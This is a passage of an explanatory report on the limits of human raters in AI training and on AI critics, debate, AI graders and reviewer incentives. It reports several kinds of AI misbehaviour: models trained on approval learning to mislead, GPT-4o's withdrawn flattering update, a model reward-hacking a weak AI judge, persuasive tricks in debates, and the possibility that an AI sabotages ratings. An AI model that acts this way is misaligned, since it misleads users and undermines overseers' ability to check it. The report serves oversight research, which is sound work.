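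They repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their copy of the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval can teach models to mislead.

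The original study therefore probably exaggerates how often ordinary training has this effect. Together, the two studies suggest that what a judge can check matters a great deal. A rater with three minutes and no access to the source is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. A developer can give that rater more time and the source text, or an AI critic that points out possible errors.

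### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

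The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It called its later explanation an early assessment, so how much the thumbs-up data contributed remains uncertain.

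Before the launch, the update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery. The company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

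A few skilled testers had noticed a problem that didn't show up in a much larger set of user ratings. Hiring better testers wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI had also given their doubts more weight. The users may have been careful and honest. A thumbs-up can accurately record that someone enjoyed an answer, but it's a mistake to treat that as evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the numbers look good.

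### How persuasive AI has become

Raters now judge models that can be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed British political issues or a charity with an AI model or a human. The AI shifted people's political views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI also increased charity donations by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

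The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People hardly noticed when these claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. People's sense of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

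Rating differs from these experiments because raters know they have to judge an answer and may be able to look things up. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces this behavior. They do show how much a reader can miss when a model makes claims faster than anyone can check them. Most of the effect on political views had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but that doesn't protect ratings, which raters give minutes after reading. A developer could have raters check a long answer one claim at a time.

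### Public votes and leaderboards

In August 2024, the organizers of Arena, the public voting site, estimated how much the length and formatting of answers affected its rankings by adding both to the Bradley-Terry calculation. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models with wordy, heavily formatted answers fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This kind of adjustment can go too far, because the extra words in a long answer sometimes make it better.

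If developers train on such votes, their models may pick up the voters' habits. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on Arena data can help a model answer Arena's kind of question. When the researchers raised that data's share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real improvement on those questions, but companies with more of the data still have an advantage. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about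 a fifth of the Arena data.

Rankings can also mislead even when every voter judges well. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Arena let some companies publish only their best results. If 27 equally good models each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishing every score would remedy this. Several of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they had shared their recommendations with Arena's organizers before publication.

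### When raters misjudge what the model can do

A rater can fully understand an action and still be wrong about whether the model can carry it out. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If raters prefer it because they assume the car will drive perfectly, training may teach an imperfect car to take that road, and the car could fall off the cliff.

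The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by showing some people a video of the car driving well, others a video of it drifting and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving, a small but statistically significant difference. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either. The result needs repeating because only 138 of the 259 participants remained after quality checks and balancing, and the analysis used only answers they were extremely confident about.

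A simulation suggests how much these beliefs could matter. An agent crossed a grid with dangerous squares and sometimes moved at random. Simulated raters held different beliefs about how often it did so. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this trained it to an average score of 7.92, while raters who expected random moves half the time trained it to 3.47. Correct beliefs gave the best score at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, raters who wrongly thought the agent never moved at random did better.

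Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limits and regularly showing them how the current version behaves. This could matter for AI agents that act on a computer. A rater who doesn't know those limits might approve a quick plan to delete and rebuild a database, which is sensible only if the agent can be trusted to finish it.

### Testing whether raters are the bottleneck

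A fair test of the bottleneck claim changes one thing at a time and spends the same extra amount on each change. For a project with 20,000 comparisons, it could look like this:

| Version | Judgments | Number of comparisons | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Usual raters | 20,000 | Usual |
| Better judging | Experts, or usual raters with more time and sources | The same 20,000 | Usual |
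| More data | Usual raters | As many more as the money buys | Usual |
| Better method | Usual raters | The same 20,000 | Improved |

The developer should score every version of the model on questions with known answers and also ask the usual raters which version they prefer. If they prefer a new version that is no more accurate, training has probably exploited their mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that a finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of one rater's effort, so the test should compare groups of raters.

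When errors are random, the developer can estimate in advance whether more accurate raters or more ratings are likely to be better value. By the 1/θ² rule, reducing errors from 30% to 20% justifies paying up to about 2.25 times as much per rating. Above that price, buying more ratings from the usual raters is better value. No such price exists when most raters share a mistake, because more ratings from them won't correct it.

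Of the published tests above, the closest is by Sun and colleagues, who varied the error rate, the number of ratings (from 5,000 to 40,000) and the method. At a moderate error rate, the classifier beat the Bradley-Terry approach at every amount of data and improved more steadily as data was added. But the Bradley-Terry approach won when errors were rare, so the best method depends on how often raters make mistakes. A developer that changes only one factor at a time could miss this, so it should also vary them together if its budget allows.

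Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of pairs, which the table leaves out, may be a bottleneck. When two answers to the same prompt were very similar, comparing them often produced a reward model that was no use for picking better answers. Comparing answers to different prompts worked much better. Simulated raters can do this easily, but a person might struggle to say whether advice about a deposit is better than a poem.

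Gao and colleagues tested whether changes in method could make up for noisy ratings. Stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model didn't help, but filtering out comparisons that seemed unreliable helped with some kinds of noise. Chandna and colleagues showed that restoring missing text can produce a large gain without changing the raters. Yeh and colleagues improved a model by cleaning real human ratings, though they measured the improvement with GPT-4 as the judge.

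None of these studies compared better human judging with more data at equal cost. Simulated raters make only the errors that researchers program into them, and these simulations left out mistakes that many people share. A developer that already pays experts to recheck some of its data could run the equal-cost comparison on a small scale. It would train one reward model on the original verdicts, another on the experts' verdicts for the same items, and a third on as many extra ordinary ratings as the experts' fees would have bought.

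## Using AI to assist or replace raters

Expert ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models for part of the judging. For the tenant's question, an AI critic could flag the wrong deadline in answer B for the rater, or two AI models could debate the answers in front of her, one defending A and the other B. An AI grader could also score both answers without a rater, using a written rule that legal deadlines must be right.

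| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Points out possible flaws in an answer | Which flaws are real, how much they matter and what the critic missed |
| Debate | Two models argue for different answers | Which side is right |
| AI grading | Scores answers against written principles or a rubric | What the principles should say, and whether the grader applies them correctly |

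### AI critics and their false alarms

The best-known AI critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. They then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to write critiques that contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The researchers thought people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular software libraries. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

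The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's. When the researchers made the critic list more problems, it reported more bugs of both kinds, real and nonexistent. They couldn't say which balance was best, because they never trained a model on ratings made with the critic's help.

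McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates how much the critiques influenced people, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers. Persuasive critiques may also have led some people to lower correct ratings.

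False alarms take up reviewers' time. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics chose which labels a person should recheck. On a set of about 50,000 images, the best critic sent people 2,692 labels that turned out to be correct, compared with 4,866 when the researchers chose labels at random. Across six datasets, false alarms were about 5–15% of all items. Asking a critic to be more lenient may not reduce false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), GPT-4o marked 258 errors in a set of summaries where two people marked 176 and 154. Models marked even more when the researchers asked them to be more lenient and showed them an example of correct text.

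### How much of the AI's opinion to show

A critic that is usually right can still make raters worse on the items where it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and an AI fact-checker judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, individual people on 75.1% and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those 280 and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

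The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer to an AI when they believe it knows more than they do.

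Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when the doubtful sentences were judged by a majority of people who had seen only the evidence. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the assisted raters may have taken part in earlier rounds. Unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% by a later round. By then, evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

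Sending people only the doubtful items also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, about 125 of which no person would check.

AI suggestions can also bias the labels a developer uses to test the AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers did subjective labeling tasks, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the model, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who write test answers should therefore work without seeing the AI's answers.

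### Debate with human judges

A critic shows the rater only the case against an answer, while a debate shows both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

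The debate group had only about 90 people, so their true accuracy afterward could be close to the 50% that guessing would give. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gain. The researchers recruited 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%.

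A single adviser is a weak baseline because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. An adviser that chose its own answer would probably have been right more often.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
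| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. The researchers call these judges weak because the debaters are stronger models. But the AI judges started with far more correct answers than the human judges did, so a debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why a critic helps some judges and not others. One AI solved a coding or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, and in those three the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right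 solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Almost all the benefit came from the first critique, not from further rebuttals.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of ability. If so, these results suggest that the threshold depends partly on how much better the critic is than the judge, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A rater who knows no law could still benefit from a critic that does, provided she looks up the deadline it cites.

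### Judges who fall for rhetoric

Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can cancel that advantage. Each of 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story and could earn a small bonus for naming the culprit. In most of the debates, one side anchored the reader on an early claim, padded its case, reasoned fallaciously or used impressive jargon. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

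The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show that any one trick works. The researchers also kept only the tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They didn't test debates in which both sides used tricks, where the effects might cancel out. But a model that is rewarded for winning debates could learn more effective tricks.

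*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with an AI judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticize solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. With training on the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

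In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw. They could measure this because they had the correct answers. With legal questions like the tenant's, a developer would need someone who knows the law to notice that the judge was being fooled.

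### AI graders and written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model's judgments replace those of human raters as the training signal. People write the principles or rubric, and the model applies them to as many answers as the developer wants.

On narrow questions, AI graders can agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another. For *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), two experts from the research team and two AI graders judged whether 360 answers had corrected a false statement about an image. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.859 and with the AI graders at between 0.832 and 0.855. The two AI graders agreed with each other at 0.960. When one AI grader differed from the experts, the other usually did too, so a second AI grader is a poor check on the first.

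AI graders can also handle some harder tasks. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Compared with expert judgments, it scored 0.90 on a measure that combines how many of the faulty solutions it found with how many of the solutions it flagged were faulty.

AI graders do much worse on moral questions that divide people. Russo and colleagues found that single models often gave the same verdict every time on these questions. They improved the match with human opinion by 64.3% by telling the models which values people tend to mention for each type of dilemma. They took those values from people's written reasons, so the method still needs human judgments.

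An AI judge that does well on average can also fail on particular subjects. Chun compared 40 AI judges with human annotators on comments about 50 categories of people. Thirteen looked well aligned in a typical category, but 12 of those gave the wrong weight to different moral concerns in at least one category. The closed commercial models' failures were concentrated in politics. This test is strict, since a judge with only a 5% chance of failing in each of 50 categories would fail in at least one of them 92% of the time. Even so, a developer should check an AI judge separately on each sensitive subject.

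AI graders can also inherit raters' errors. Many are chatbots trained on human ratings, so they may share the raters' preference for long or confident answers. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favored longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. The models may have learned from people to favor length, but probably not to favor their own writing. Comparing a grader with ordinary raters won't reveal an inherited error, because both make it. If some raters secretly used chatbots, the comparison is partly between one AI and another.

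Whether a grader can replace raters also depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters had. A grader that applies company policy accurately can replace raters who were only extending the designers' judgment. But even a grader that perfectly predicts the votes of a representative panel can't replace it, because the votes' authority comes from who the panel's members are. Such a panel could vote on the principles instead of on individual answers.

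### Why better AI makes reviewers less careful

Many developers have an AI draft the verdicts and a person review them. As the drafts improve, the reviewer finds fewer errors and has less reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from their business school, Wharton, says that an organization might sensibly do without reviewers and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

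Suppose an AI drafts 100 verdicts. The reviewer can accept a draft unread or spend two minutes checking it, which costs her 50 cents' worth of effort at $15 an hour. Checking always reveals an error if there is one. The developer pays her an amount R for every final verdict that is correct. If the AI's error rate is p, checking raises her chance of earning R from 1 − p to 1, so it is worth her while only if

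p × R ≥ $0.50

| AI error rate | Errors in 100 drafts | Smallest R that makes checking worthwhile | Total pay for 100 correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | $2.50 | $250 |
| 5% | 5 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | $50 | $5,000 |

Checking all 100 drafts takes $50 worth of the reviewer's effort in every row. But when the error rate is 1%, the developer has to pay $5,000 to get one mistake corrected, because a reviewer who accepted everything unread would already earn $4,950. In theory, the developer could fine her $50 per error instead, but few raters could afford to take a job on those terms.

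A bonus for passing gold questions has the same weakness if the reviewer also sees AI drafts for those questions. If the drafts are 99% accurate, a reviewer who accepts them all will get at least 18 of 20 gold questions right 99.9% of the time.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that every scheme that pays only for accuracy has this problem if pay can't be negative. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to 1/p, as it does in the table. A more complex formula might slow the growth, but the cost would still rise without limit as errors became rarer.

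### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. On a random share ρ of the items, the developer shows the reviewer a draft it knows to be wrong and pays her a bonus b if she corrects it. In the example, the developer could plant errors in five of the 100 drafts and pay slightly more than $10 for each correction. The reviewer would then earn just over $50 for checking everything, which covers her effort. The bonuses would cost the same whether the AI's own error rate was 20% or 1%.

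When the reviewer can choose any level of effort e, she does best where

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much of a burden that extra effort is to her. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so better drafts don't weaken her reason to check.

This result depends on several assumptions:

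- The reviewer knows how often the developer plants errors and what it pays for finding them, and she chooses whatever level of effort leaves her best off.
- She can't recognize a planted error without doing the same check that would reveal a real one.
- With full effort, she would catch every error, so she must already have the necessary knowledge.
- The developer knows the right answer to every item where it plants an error.

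The second assumption is the hardest to meet. A developer can plant errors in good drafts, but the changes may look unnatural. It can also reuse real mistakes that people caught before, but these leave out the kinds that nobody caught. The developer must also keep the planted errors out of the training data.

Yin and colleagues report that their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, cut the budget needed for two statistical tasks by about 70% and 80%. But they used simulated reviewers who matched the model's assumptions, and real people may not. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), targeted bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also make people rely less on the AI even when it clearly outperformed them.

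Another approach is to send reviewers only the items where the AI is likely to be wrong. The summary from Wharton recommends using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. In Jain and colleagues' trial, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but on 39.5% of the doubtful ones. In the example above, reviewing only the doubtful sentences would lower the necessary payment per correct verdict from about $4.07 to $1.27. Reviewers would not see the AI's confident mistakes, so the developer would also need planted errors or random checks among the confident verdicts.

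Reviewers may also lose skill as the AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from handling the AI's failures and forget when they don't work on cases themselves. To keep their skill constant, they must handle a share of cases themselves equal to γ / (φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn from failures, and γ is how fast they forget. If φ is ten times γ, the share rises from a third when the AI fails on 20% of cases to 91% when it fails on 1%. These rates are illustrative, but the model suggests a developer should give reviewers some items without an AI draft.

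### Does AI remove the limit or move it?

There is a good case that AI help removes the limit human raters place on oversight. CriticGPT found bugs that experienced programmers missed, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker beat a majority vote of people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. McAleese and colleagues expect models to keep improving while human intelligence stays the same.

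The opposing view is that oversight becomes limited by the few people who write principles and rubrics and check the graders. If one of the writers got the deadline wrong, the mistake would affect every answer the grader scores.

Having fewer people make these decisions could also improve them. A project that spends five minutes on each of 20,000 comparisons uses about 1,670 hours of human work. If an AI made the comparisons using 50 written principles, people could spend about 33 hours on each principle instead. Several experts could draft each principle separately, argue about the differences and test the result on difficult cases. But this only works if the developer spends the saved time on the principles.

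AI help seems to solve much of the problem when raters are careless and some of it when they lack knowledge, but it doesn't settle what a model should value. Jain and colleagues argue that people's values keep changing, so developers will have to keep asking people what they want in new situations. They also point out that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the ratings it gives, which is a reason to keep people involved in checking AI.

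Random spot checks by people can show whether a grader is reliable, but only if the people notice its mistakes. If they would notice every error and find none in 300 verdicts, the grader's error rate is probably below 1%. If they would miss half the errors, they need to check about 600 verdicts for the same assurance. Almost everything these checkers read will be correct, so they are the raters who most need the planted errors.
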